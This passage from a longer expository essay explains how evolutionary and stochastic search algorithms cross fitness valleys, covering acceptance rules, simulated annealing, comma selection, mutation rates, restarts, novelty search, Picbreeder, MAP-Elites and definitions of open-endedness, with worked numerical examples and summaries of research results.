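Small populations can also evolve to lose less fitness to drift. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 programs and another 100 populations of 10,000. They then took the most common program from each and evolved it for 1,000 generations in populations of only 50. Programs from the small populations typically lost 1% of their fitness, and those from the large ones lost 6%. The small populations had settled on fitness peaks where few mutations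 were slightly harmful, though these peaks were somewhat lower.

Whether harmful mutations help on balance also depends on the mutation rate. According to the summary archived with the 2013 Avida paper's data, the benefit shrank or disappeared when the researchers raised or lowered the rate substantially, but it survived when they let the programs recombine. At a low rate, the second mutation probably arrives too late, and at a high rate, the load of harmful mutations probably cancels out the gain.

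*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* explains a further difficulty: harmful mutations lower a population's fitness continuously, while the benefits of adaptation come later. A computer search that stores its best candidate is safe from Muller's ratchet, but it still uses up tests on weaker ones. Covert's 50 populations produced roughly 22 billion programs, and the replays confirmed 11 stepping stones among them. The true number is probably higher, because Covert replayed only mutations that lasted to the end of a run. Even so, a search that can run only a few hundred tests would need far better odds of finding a stepping stone than random mutation gives.

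## When an algorithm should accept a worse candidate

In nature, chance and population size determine how long a harmful variant survives, but the designer of a search algorithm can write a rule for it. For simple algorithms, mathematicians can prove how many variants the search must test on average, under each rule, before it finds the best candidate.

### Three acceptance rules

The simplest algorithms hold one candidate, make one variant and decide which of the two to keep. Write Δf for the variant's fitness minus the parent's, so that Δf is negative for a harmful variant. Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, compared three such algorithms on strings of n bits:

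- **The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm** is elitist. It flips each bit with probability 1/n, so it changes one bit on average but sometimes several. It accepts the variant if Δf ≥ 0 and rejects it otherwise.
- **The Metropolis algorithm** flips one random bit. It accepts every variant with Δf ≥ 0, and accepts a harmful one with probability e^(Δf/T). The number T, called the temperature, sets the tolerance.
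- **Strong-selection weak-mutation (SSWM)** comes from population genetics. It flips one random bit and accepts the variant with the probability that a single such mutant would take over a population of N members.

Kimura worked out that last probability. With β for the strength of selection, it is

(1 − e^(−2βΔf)) / (1 − e^(−2NβΔf))

and 1/N when Δf is zero. The algorithm doesn't simulate the N members, and N is only a number in the formula. The rule assumes that mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next arrives, which leaves no room for stochastic tunnelling. Even an improvement can fail, as in a natural population.

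These are the acceptance probabilities with T = 1, N = 2 and β = 0.5:

| Change in fitness | (1+1) algorithm | Metropolis | SSWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Raising N to 10 cuts the chance that SSWM accepts a one-point loss to about 1 in 13,000, while SSWM still accepts a one-point gain 63% of the time.

### Length against depth

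Suppose a string has 100 bits and a better candidate differs from the current one in three specific bits. Changing only one or two of them lowers fitness. The elitist algorithm must flip those three bits and leave the other 97 alone, all in one mutation. The probability is

(1/100)³ × (99/100)⁹⁷ ≈ 0.00000038

so the jump takes about 2.7 million trials on average.

Metropolis can walk through the valley one bit at a time. To keep the sums simple, suppose it must flip the bits in a fixed order, and that any other flip is too harmful to accept. The first two flips each lower fitness by the same amount, and the third reaches the better candidate. If a is the probability of accepting each step down, the average number of trials is

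100 × (1 + 3/a + 2/a²)

At T = 1, a valley two points deep has a = 0.37, and the walk takes about 2,400 trials. If the valley is ten points deep, each step down is five points, a is 0.0067, and the walk takes 4.4 million trials, which is slower than the jump. The two methods take equally long at a depth of about 9.5 points.

Now stretch the valley so that the better candidate is four flips away, but keep the same total depth:

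| Bits to change | Elitist jump | Walk, depth 2 | Walk, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 million | 2,400 | 4.4 million |
| 4 | 262 million | 3,500 | 4.7 million |

The extra bit makes the jump about 100 times slower but has little effect on the walk. Oliveto and colleagues prove the general version. If the nearest point at least as fit as the start is ℓ flips away, the elitist algorithm needs a number of trials that grows as n^ℓ. For a valley of depth d, Metropolis needs roughly

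n · e^(d/T)

trials, plus the time to climb the far slope. SSWM behaves in much the same way. The jump therefore depends on the valley's length and the walk on its depth.

Oliveto and colleagues also put many valleys in a row, with each peak a little higher than the last. Metropolis sometimes goes back to a lower peak, but the odds favour the higher one by e^(h/T) to 1, where h is the height difference between neighbouring peaks. With T = 1 and h = 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. This is enough for steady progress, so the total time is roughly the time for one valley multiplied by the number of valleys.

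### Losing good solutions

A higher temperature would speed up the walk in the example. If Metropolis accepted every step on the path, it would cross in 600 trials at any depth, but only because it has nowhere else to go. On most problems, a search that freely accepts worse candidates also undoes its earlier progress.

OneMax, where the score is the number of 1s and there are no valleys, shows how much accepting losses can slow a search. For 100 bits and a random start, a search that flips one bit at a time and rejects all losses needs about 450 trials. It needs about 580 if it accepts one in a hundred losses, and about 156,000 if it accepts one in ten. At one in ten, the search stalls when about nine bits are still wrong. Harmful flips are then about ten times as common as helpful ones, so accepting a tenth of them cancels the gains.

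Accepting worse candidates can be a poor strategy even on a problem that seems to suit it. Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, studied Cliff, a problem in which the score rises with the number of 1s, drops once by d points when m bits are still wrong, and then rises again up to the best string. A search needs to accept only one loss to pass the drop. Yet even at the best possible temperature, Metropolis is slower on most versions of Cliff than a (1+1) algorithm with a well-chosen mutation rate. When d is a whole number, Metropolis can be faster, but only by a modest constant factor according to their bounds.

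After stepping down the cliff, Metropolis usually goes straight back up. With 150 bits and the cliff at 142 ones, a search that has reached 143 ones has seven flips that lead onwards and 143 that lead back to the cliff top. Metropolis accepts any of them because they all raise the score, so it goes back about 95% of the time. On the path that Oliveto and colleagues used, steps forward and back were equally likely, which partly explains why tolerance did so well there. The elitist algorithm also has more higher-scoring points to jump to on Cliff than in the three-bit example. If the drop is three points, it can reach a higher score by flipping any five of the eight wrong bits, and there are 56 ways to choose them.

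In experiments with 150 bits and a drop of three points, Doerr and colleagues found Metropolis clearly slower than every elitist algorithm they tried, at all three temperatures. It did better when they let it flip several bits at once. They conclude that theorists still don't fully understand why Metropolis works so well in practice.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 1983, is the Metropolis algorithm with a falling temperature. The search accepts large losses early, before it has found a good candidate, and rejects almost every loss by the end. A common schedule multiplies the temperature by a fixed number slightly below 1 after every trial. If the temperature starts at 10 and the multiplier is 0.999, the search accepts 90% of one-point losses at first, 37% after 2,300 trials, and about one in 22,000 after 4,600.

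Ingo Wegener proved in 2005 that cooling can succeed where every fixed temperature fails. His example was the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks which set of links connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. If the search adds or removes one link at a time, it can swap a heavy link for a light one only by adding the light one first, which briefly raises the total weight. A high temperature allows swaps among the heavy links but keeps scrambling the light ones, and a low temperature freezes the heavy ones in place. A falling temperature can settle the heavy links first and the light ones later. Doerr, Rajabi and Witt (2022) proved in *Simulated Annealing is a Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for the Minimum Spanning Tree* that slow enough cooling gets within any chosen percentage of the lowest weight in polynomial time. Fast exact methods exist for this problem,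 so the result matters because it helps explain annealing.

Bruce Hajek showed that an annealing search is sure to find the best solution eventually only if the temperature falls no faster than c/log(t) after t steps, where c is the depth of the deepest local optimum that isn't the best overall. If that depth is 10, a search cooling at that limit reaches a temperature of 1 after about 22,000 steps but needs about 485 million to reach 0.5. This is usually too slow, so practical schedules cool faster and give up the guarantee.

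If designers can estimate how long a search takes to escape a local minimum, they can use a simpler temperature schedule. Ramachandran and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Escaping Local Minima*, derived an exact formula for the average time that Metropolis needs to leave a V-shaped basin. They then ran searches that started at a temperature of 10 and switched once to 3. Searches with a well-timed switch found the best solution sooner than searches that stayed at 10. The slower the escape predicted by the formula, the later the best time to switch.

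### Comma selection

In comma selection, which discards every parent in each generation, the designer sets the tolerance for worse candidates through the number of offspring rather than a temperature. If each of a candidate's n bits flips with probability 1/n, about 37% of offspring are exact copies of their parent. A search with one parent can move to a worse candidate only when none of the offspring is a copy. The chance of producing no copies is 63% with one offspring, 10% with five, 1% with ten and 0.01% with twenty.

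The useful range for the number of offspring per generation is narrow. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, 2020) gives a minimum of about 2.18 · ln(n) for efficient search on OneMax, or ten offspring for 100 bits. The search loses good candidates faster than it finds better ones if it has far fewer offspring, and with many more it hardly ever loses a good candidate, so it behaves like an elitist search.

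With several parents, the number of offspring per parent is a good measure of selection pressure, which is how strongly the rules favour better candidates. Suppose ten parents have 20 offspring. The best parent gets two on average, of which 0.74 are exact copies, so its line tends to die out. With 40 offspring, the best parent leaves about 1.5 exact copies, so its line tends to grow. The boundary is at e, or about 2.7 offspring per parent. Per Kristian Lehre proved that the search needs exponential time below this boundary on any problem with only a few best solutions.

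Doerr looked for a middle range of offspring per parent in which comma selection would be useful on Jump, and found none. On this problem, the score rises with the number of 1s until the search is a few bits short of the best string, then falls with every further step towards it. With two or more offspring per parent, comma selection was essentially no faster than the elitist version, so it stopped helping at a lower ratio than the one at which it became safe.

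*Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling, 2024) reports the opposite result for a version of OneMax in which a few randomly chosen strings get a bonus of random size. An elitist search eventually lands on one of these false peaks. Near the best string, it is then more likely to find another string with a bigger bonus than one with enough extra 1s to beat its current score. It therefore moves from one false peak to a taller one, often losing 1s, and needs more than polynomial time for many common distributions of the bonus. Comma selection drops a false peak as soon as one generation contains no copy of it, and reaches the best string in about n · log(n) trials.

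If every bonus is the same size, the elitist search is slower by at most a factor of about n · log(n). The larger slowdown comes from the bonuses' random heights, and scores in real searches are probably uneven in a similar way. These false peaks are also easy to leave because the ordinary slope continues all around them, whereas Jump's slope leads straight back to the false peak.

Some algorithms adjust the number of offspring as they run, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. One version also resets the number when it gets too large. *Hard Problems are Easier for Success-based Parameter Control* (2022) reports that this version solves Cliff in about n · log(n) trials, because it can drop off the cliff just after a reset, while it has few offspring. However, *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms Are Slow on Multimodal Landscapes* (2024) finds that the same method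 is slow on OneMax with planted peaks. The number of offspring rarely falls low enough there for the search to replace its current candidate with a worse one, so the search stays on false peaks much as an elitist search would.

A search can also keep only the better candidates but choose parents more often from the lower-ranked ones among them. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) analyses this approach. On two problems with several local optima, it worked better than choosing parents at random. On one of them, the search explored the branches one at a time and abandoned each local optimum only when it turned out not to be the best.

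### Accepting losses in phases

Timing matters as well as the amount of tolerance. *How the Move Acceptance Hyper-Heuristic Copes With Local Optima* (2023) describes a method that decides at random, at every step, whether to accept anything or only improvements. This works well on Cliff, where one accepted loss can be enough. On Jump, the search may need to accept several losses in a row. If it accepts everything on one step in 100, a run of three such steps begins only about once in a million steps.

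In *Speeding Up Hyper-Heuristics With Markov-Chain Operator Selection*, Bendahi, Doerr and colleagues (2025) group the tolerant steps into phases. For a gap of m bits, this cuts the time on Jump from at least about n^(2m−1) to at most about n^(m+1). They then accept only losses during the tolerant phases, which brings the time down to about n³ · log(n), however wide the gap is. This works because Jump's score keeps falling until the search is one bit away from the best string, so a search that accepts only losses keeps moving through the valley instead of turning back.

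The result depends on the test problems, whose scores rise and fall with the number of 1s. In a real program, most changes that lower the score lead nowhere near a better solution. More generally, an algorithm that accepts worse candidates in a few concentrated bursts can cross a valley that it would not cross if it accepted the same number at scattered times.

### Larger mutations

An elitist search can also cross valleys by making larger mutations. The usual recommendation is to flip each bit with probability 1/n, the best rate for OneMax, but on Jump with a gap of m bits, the best rate is m/n. In the three-bit example, raising the rate from 1/100 to 3/100 cuts the average wait from 2.7 million trials to about 710,000.

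The best rate can be far higher still. Kelley (2026), in *All Constant Mutation Rates for the (1+1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proved that for any rate between 0 and 1, there is a problem whose best mutation rate is as close to it as one likes. The proof uses a function called DistantSteppingStones. For a rate of 0.3 and 100 bits, it works out as follows:

| Number of 1s | Score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 |
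| 51 | 2 |
| 53 | 3 |
| 58 | 4 |
| 70 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 |
| any other number | 0 |

The spacing of the stepping stones comes from running the search backwards. Mutating the all-ones string at a rate of 0.3 leaves 70 ones on average, mutating the result leaves 58, and so on towards 50. The search has to retrace these steps. Each stepping stone scores higher than the last, so the search never needs to accept a loss, but it has to jump over the zero-scoring strings in between.

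The last jump must flip 30 particular bits and leave the other 70 alone. That takes about 3 × 10²⁶ trials at a mutation rate of 0.3, and about 2 × 10⁶⁰ at 1/100. Even the higher rate is far too slow to be practical. Kelley's theorem therefore rules out a universal best mutation rate, but it doesn't show that very high rates are useful on ordinary problems.

A safer way to get large jumps is to vary the size of the mutations, making many small ones and an occasional big one. An algorithm of this type was among the fastest in the Cliff experiments of Doerr and colleagues, and it can be used without knowing the length of the valley in advance.

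### Restarts, and how to choose

Restarting from a new random candidate gives up all progress, but it protects against a bad start. It also means that each run can be less reliable. If each run fails 32% of the time, four independent runs will all fail only about 1% of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%.

In *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026) apply this idea to problems with continuous variables. They run several noisy searches at a fixed temperature, keep the best point that any run visited, and improve it with plain gradient descent. Because they keep only the best point, each run can be less reliable, so the temperature can be higher. In their analysis, the time classical annealing needs grows exponentially as the required accuracy gets finer, while their method needs only a little more descent at the end.

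Restarts also become less effective when there are many variables, because independent samples rarely land near the best solution. Kontoyiannis and Meyn show that with d variables, the error of the best of N samples at a fixed temperature shrinks only as N^(−2/d). With 100 variables, doubling the number of samples reduces the error by little more than 1%.

As a rough guide, the choice depends on these features of the problem:

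| Feature of the problem | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Small changes lead steadily to better scores | Reject losses and keep mutations small |
| Valleys are shallow but many changes long | Accept small losses |
| Many isolated false peaks on a general upward slope | Comma selection with just enough offspring |
| Valleys are deep but only a few changes long | Reject losses and use larger mutations |
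| Valleys of unknown length | Mix small and large mutations |
| Results depend heavily on the starting point | Restart, and keep the best result |

Designers rarely know in advance how deep or long the valleys are, but a few short elitist runs from different starting points can give a rough idea. If the runs end at very different scores, restarts are a good first choice because they take little effort. If they all get stuck at about the same score, more restarts probably won't help, and larger mutations or some tolerance for worse candidates are worth trying. In either case, the program should store the best candidate it has found so that the search can move on to worse ones without losing it. A larger archive can also keep other candidates to return to.

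## Keeping candidates because they are different

An acceptance rule depends only on how much worse a variant scores, so it treats a broken copy of the best candidate the same as an equally low-scoring candidate that works in a completely new way. Some search methods also measure how a candidate differs from the others, and keep a low scorer if the population has nothing else like it.

### Speciation in NEAT

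NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves the wiring of neural networks as well as their weights. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen start from networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs, and let mutation add nodes and connections. A new connection has a random weight, so it often lowers fitness at first. The network needs some generations of weight changes before the connection becomes useful, but smaller networks, which evolution can tune faster, would normally replace the larger network before then.

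NEAT gives these networks time by dividing the population into species. Every new connection gets a serial number, which its descendants inherit, so the program can line up any two networks and see which connections they share. The distance between them is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

Here W is the average difference between the weights of shared connections, and N is the number of connections in the larger network. E and D count the connections that only one network has. E counts those newer than every connection in the other network, and D counts the rest. The designer sets c₁, c₂ and c₃. A network joins the first species whose representative is close enough, or starts a new species if none is.

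The program then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, so a species gets offspring in proportion to its average fitness, whatever its size. Suppose one species has 90 networks with a fitness of 10, and another has ten networks with a new structure and a fitness of 8. The new structure would get 8% of the offspring if they were allocated by undivided fitness, but it gets 44% under NEAT's rule. The protection is temporary, because a species whose best fitness hasn't improved for 15 generations isn't allowed to reproduce.

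Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a task in which a network pushes a cart back and forth to keep two poles upright. The full method needed 3,600 evaluations on average and never failed. Without speciation, a quarter of the runs failed and the rest needed about seven times as many evaluations. But that version also started from random networks, because new structure could not have survived without speciation. A third version, which started from random networks but kept speciation, was almost as slow, and 5% of its runs failed. The slowdown therefore came mostly from the random start. The evidence for speciation itself is the difference in failures between the two versions that started from random networks, which was five in 20 runs without speciation and one in 20 with it.

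### Deception

NEAT still rewards fitness, so it can fail on deceptive problems, where a rising score leads away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. You have to push your fingers further in to get them out, but a score based on how far apart your fingers are would fall as you did this.

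As a working definition, they call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. This is rather loose, since people can disagree about what is reasonable. But under this definition the fault lies with the scoring rule, and they doubt that any method relying only on a sufficiently bad score can work well.

Protecting unusual genotypes, as NEAT does, may not help much with deception, because two robots with very different wiring can drive into the same dead end.

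### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's solution, which they first published in 2008, ignores the score and rewards new behaviour:

1. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did.
2. The program runs each candidate and compares its descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
3. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours.
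4. The most novel candidates become parents, and any candidate above a set novelty threshold also goes into the archive.
5. The search stops when a candidate happens to reach the goal.

In symbols, with μᵢ for the i-th nearest neighbour, the novelty of x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from both of its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. One that stops at 8 metres is 5 and 6 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 5.5. It becomes a parent even if the exit is at the other end of the corridor.

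A behaviour becomes less novel as more candidates show it. In a population of robots that can't yet walk, a robot that falls over in a new way does well at first. Once the search has found the easy ways to fall, a robot can be new only by staying up for longer. The archive stops the population from going back to behaviours it has already tried.

### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with fitness-based search on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. The fitness score was how close a robot ended up to the goal, and the behaviour descriptor was the position where it stopped. They ran both searches using NEAT with the same settings, so only the reward differed. In a third version, they gave every robot a random fitness, which made selection random. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

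| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for fitness on the hard maze is four.) Searching for fitness solved the medium maze every time, but it took three times as many evaluations as searching for novelty. In the hard maze, a robot has to pass through areas with much lower scores before it can reach the goal, and the score was no more useful than random numbers. NEAT's speciation was switched on throughout and didn't prevent this.

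They designed the mazes to be deceptive, so the second experiment is a fairer test. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and its controller sensed only whether each foot was touching the ground. The descriptor was the robot's position at every second. Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search walked 6.8 metres. Only three of the 50 fitness-based runs produced a robot that walked more than four metres. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps, which suggests that they had converged on lunging forward and falling.

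Novelty search does not select for refinements to a solution once it has found one. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment with a different algorithm in 2009. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty alone was again fastest, but that combining novelty with fitness gave more exact solutions.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures. Users picked the images they liked from a set, and the program made variants of those. Secretan, Beato and colleagues explain in *Picbreeder* that users could publish their results and other people could continue from them. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images in seven years. A small neural network produced each picture by calculating the brightness of every point, and NEAT evolved the networks.

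One of the best-known images looks like a skull. Its ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users chose those pictures because they liked them for their own sake, and nobody would have guessed that a skull would follow.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then tried to re-evolve six Picbreeder images by using them as targets. They used the same software, but a program chose the parents by how closely their images matched the target. Each run had 150 candidates and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

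| Image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Users had reached the skull after 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images. The automatic runs each tried about 4.5 million images without reaching it. Even the successful runs produced needlessly complex networks. Those for the crescent averaged 26 connections, compared with seven in the original.

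Woolley and Stanley argue that the search would have done worse if the program had compared images better, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and a good measure of resemblance would reject them. I think that is right, but there is also a selection effect. They picked images that somebody had already found, out of thousands, and any particular lucky find is hard to repeat. They say that evolving the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to the goal is a poor guide to stepping stones, but it doesn't show that a search without a goal is a good way to get a particular thing. Picbreeder's users also chose images by taste, which a novelty score doesn't measure.

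### MAP-Elites

Novelty search treats a good walker and a bad one alike if they are equally unusual. Quality-diversity methods look for candidates that are different from one another and also good of their kind. The most popular one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

1. The designer chooses a score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into steps. This gives a grid of cells.
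2. The program generates some random candidates, scores them and puts each one in the cell that matches its features.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
4. It scores the copy and measures its features. If the matching cell is empty, the copy goes in. If the cell is full, the copy has to beat the occupant, and the loser is discarded.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

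In a small example with invented numbers, the score is a robot's speed, and the features are its weight and number of legs. The search starts with two heavy robots. Robot A has four legs and a speed of 5, and robot B has six legs and a speed of 6.

| Parent | Offspring | Cell | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | heavy, six legs | 4 | discarded, because B is faster |
| A | D | light, four legs | 2 | kept, because the cell is empty |
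| B | E | heavy, six legs | 7 | replaces B |
| D | F | light, two legs | 9 | kept, and now the fastest robot |

The grid now looks like this:

| | Two legs | Four legs | Six legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Light** | F: 9 | D: 2 | empty |
| **Heavy** | empty | A: 5 | E: 7 |

D was the slowest robot, but it became the parent of the fastest. A search that kept only the three fastest robots would have thrown D away and kept C.

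MAP-Elites keeps only the best candidate in each cell, however it compares with candidates in other cells. It discarded C, which was twice as fast as D, because it already had a better robot of C's type. It also discards a neutral variant that lands in its parent's cell, so the basic method can't drift along a plateau unless the drift changes one of the chosen features.

Choosing parents at random is inefficient. The slowest robot in the grid is as likely to be chosen as the fastest, and on a grid with 10,000 filled cells, the best candidate produces, on average, one offspring in 10,000. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that the method needs a great many evaluations. A program search limited to 90 tests couldn't fill a grid of 100 cells.

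### Do the winners come from other cells?

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks whose task was to detect whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both the left and the right. The features were a network's total connection cost and how modular it was. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, and an older quality-diversity method, running each 20 times. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid and also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm optimized only for performance. Mouret and Clune describe the paper as a preliminary draft with data that may change.

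They also found that most of the good networks had a parent in a nearby cell, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across the grid. But these small moves added up over many generations. The full ancestries of four randomly chosen networks followed long paths through many different regions.

Four lineages are too few to say how often this happens. Passing through a cell can also make no difference to where a lineage ends up, just as most of the harmful mutations that Covert replayed made no difference. A better test is to run a separate search for each cell, so that candidates from one cell can't be parents of candidates in another. Mouret and Clune report that Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2015, and that MAP-Elites found better candidates in each cell than the separate searches did. This is fairly direct evidence that candidates from other cells are useful as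 parents.

*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) compares MAP-Elites with two searches that select candidates by score, one of which also rewards diversity. MAP-Elites produced the fastest robots and the widest range of body shapes. The ancestors of its final robots were more varied and performed better than those in the other two searches. This is better evidence for keeping good candidates of many kinds than for keeping poor ones.

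Vassiliades and Mouret suggest that this might work because the best candidates in different cells tend to lie in one small part of the space of genotypes, much as successful animal species have a lot in common. A parent from another cell may therefore be useful more for the genetic features it shares with most good candidates than for its unusual behaviour.

People use "stepping stone" loosely, sometimes for any ancestor of a good result. Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, try to make the term more precise by drawing the course of a search as a network and studying which solutions lie between others.

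### Choosing the descriptor

Someone has to decide which differences count, and a bad choice can make the search miss stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley showed this by using the fitness score as the descriptor in the hard maze. Two robots at the same distance from the goal then counted as identical, even if they were on opposite sides of it. Novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 when the descriptor was the robot's position.

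A rough descriptor seems to be good enough, though, if it separates the places a search has to pass through. The researchers also divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. With only 16 squares, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze. Grids of eight by eight squares or finer made little difference.

A good descriptor is harder to find for a program than for a robot in a maze. LoongFlow, the program search by Wan and colleagues, uses a MAP-Elites grid with features such as the length of the code and its cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate paths through it. Both are easy to calculate, but two programs of the same length may use different methods, and padding a program with useless lines can move it to a new cell.

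A trained model can do part of the evaluation. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune combined MAP-Elites with a neural network that recognises objects in images, using the network's learned categories as the cells. Nobody had to list the features by hand, but the search was limited to differences the network had learned to detect.

ShinkaEvolve, a recent program search that Wan and colleagues used for comparison, checks new code for novelty and rejects redundant programs before running them. This saves evaluations, but it could remove useful neutral variants because they look redundant.

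### Large behaviour spaces

Novelty search can waste all its evaluations if there are endless easy ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs, though searching by fitness did no better, with two.

The number of dimensions in the descriptor doesn't seem to be the main problem. In the closed maze, novelty search did about as well as before when the descriptor had 400 numbers, taken from 200 recordings of each robot's position. A robot in the closed maze usually has to steer better to get somewhere new, but without the walls it only has to leave at a slightly different angle, and it learns nothing about mazes from that.

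*Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) also warns that novelty search in a large space can spend most of its effort in regions that will never lead to anything useful. According to *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018), a search needs some push towards quality when the space is unbounded or the descriptor is unrelated to the goal.

Several methods add that push. Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimum standard that every candidate must meet before its novelty counts. They also designed a version in which candidates compete on performance only with their 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. MAP-Elites limits the problem by using a grid with a fixed number of cells, where a new candidate can take a full cell only if it is better than the one already there.

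### Stepping stones or broad sampling?

Trying more kinds of candidate may help explain why these methods do well, but the random controls show that variety alone is not enough. Random selection solved the hard maze in only four of 40 runs. In the eight-pixel task, random sampling filled more of the grid than any method except MAP-Elites, but it found worse networks than MAP-Elites did.

A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that the choice of descriptor helps the search succeed. The goal of the maze is a place, and the descriptor records where a robot stops, so a search that spreads robots across the whole floor will reach the goal sooner or later. The designers gave novelty search no information about where the goal was, but they chose to measure novelty by location, which is also what determines success. The walking experiment has the same feature, because a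 robot that walks a long way also ends up somewhere new. Novelty search may do much worse when new behaviour and success are less closely linked.

The 2015 comparison with separate searches is better evidence for stepping stones, because the separate searches also covered every cell. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) adds theoretical support. It also lists experiments on virtual creatures, soft robots and other problems in which the best solution from quality-diversity methods beat the best from searches that looked only for the best. It cautiously attributes this to wider exploration that helps the search avoid local optima. That explanation is compatible with stepping stones but doesn't require the weak candidates themselves to be useful.

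Better scores may also provide the same benefit. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that deceptive problems can be solved without any explicit rule for preserving diversity. Lehman and Stanley discuss an older approach, which splits a single goal into several objectives so that a search stuck on one can still make progress on another. For example, a coding agent's score could be split by type of task, and an agent with a low total would survive if it were the best at one type. But splitting a goal can also make a problem harder, and someone still has to choose the split, which is much the same problem as choosing a descriptor.

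## Open-ended search: inventing problems as well as solutions

All the searches described so far work on a problem set by a person. Even novelty search, which ignores the score, runs out of new behaviour once its robots have stopped in every part of the maze. Researchers in open-ended search want a process that keeps producing new and interesting results without a fixed final goal. One approach is to let the search invent new problems along with the solutions.

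### What counts as open-ended

The term comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to recreate lifelike processes in computers. They wanted to measure and reproduce two features of biological evolution: it keeps producing new forms, and some of those forms become more complex. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions in 2014:

- Individuals must meet a minimum standard before they can reproduce.
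- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard, as trees did for vines.
- Individuals must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world.
- The encoding must not limit how complex the phenotype can become.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness in a way that also covers systems that don't evolve. Under its definition, a system is open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. The observer, which can be a person or a program, tries to predict later items from earlier ones. Its average error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items is ℓ(t, T).

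- The series is novel if some later item is always harder to predict. For every T after t, there is a T′ after T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- The series is learnable if seeing more items always helps. Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Some invented errors show the pattern:

| Items seen | Error on item 30 | Error on item 40 | Error on item 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

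The errors rise along each row, so the series is novel, and fall down each column, so it is learnable.

The definition doesn't mention interest, but the observer chooses which features to predict. A student following another laboratory's papers would try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. This choice matters much as the choice of descriptor does in novelty search.

### Noise, Go and evolution

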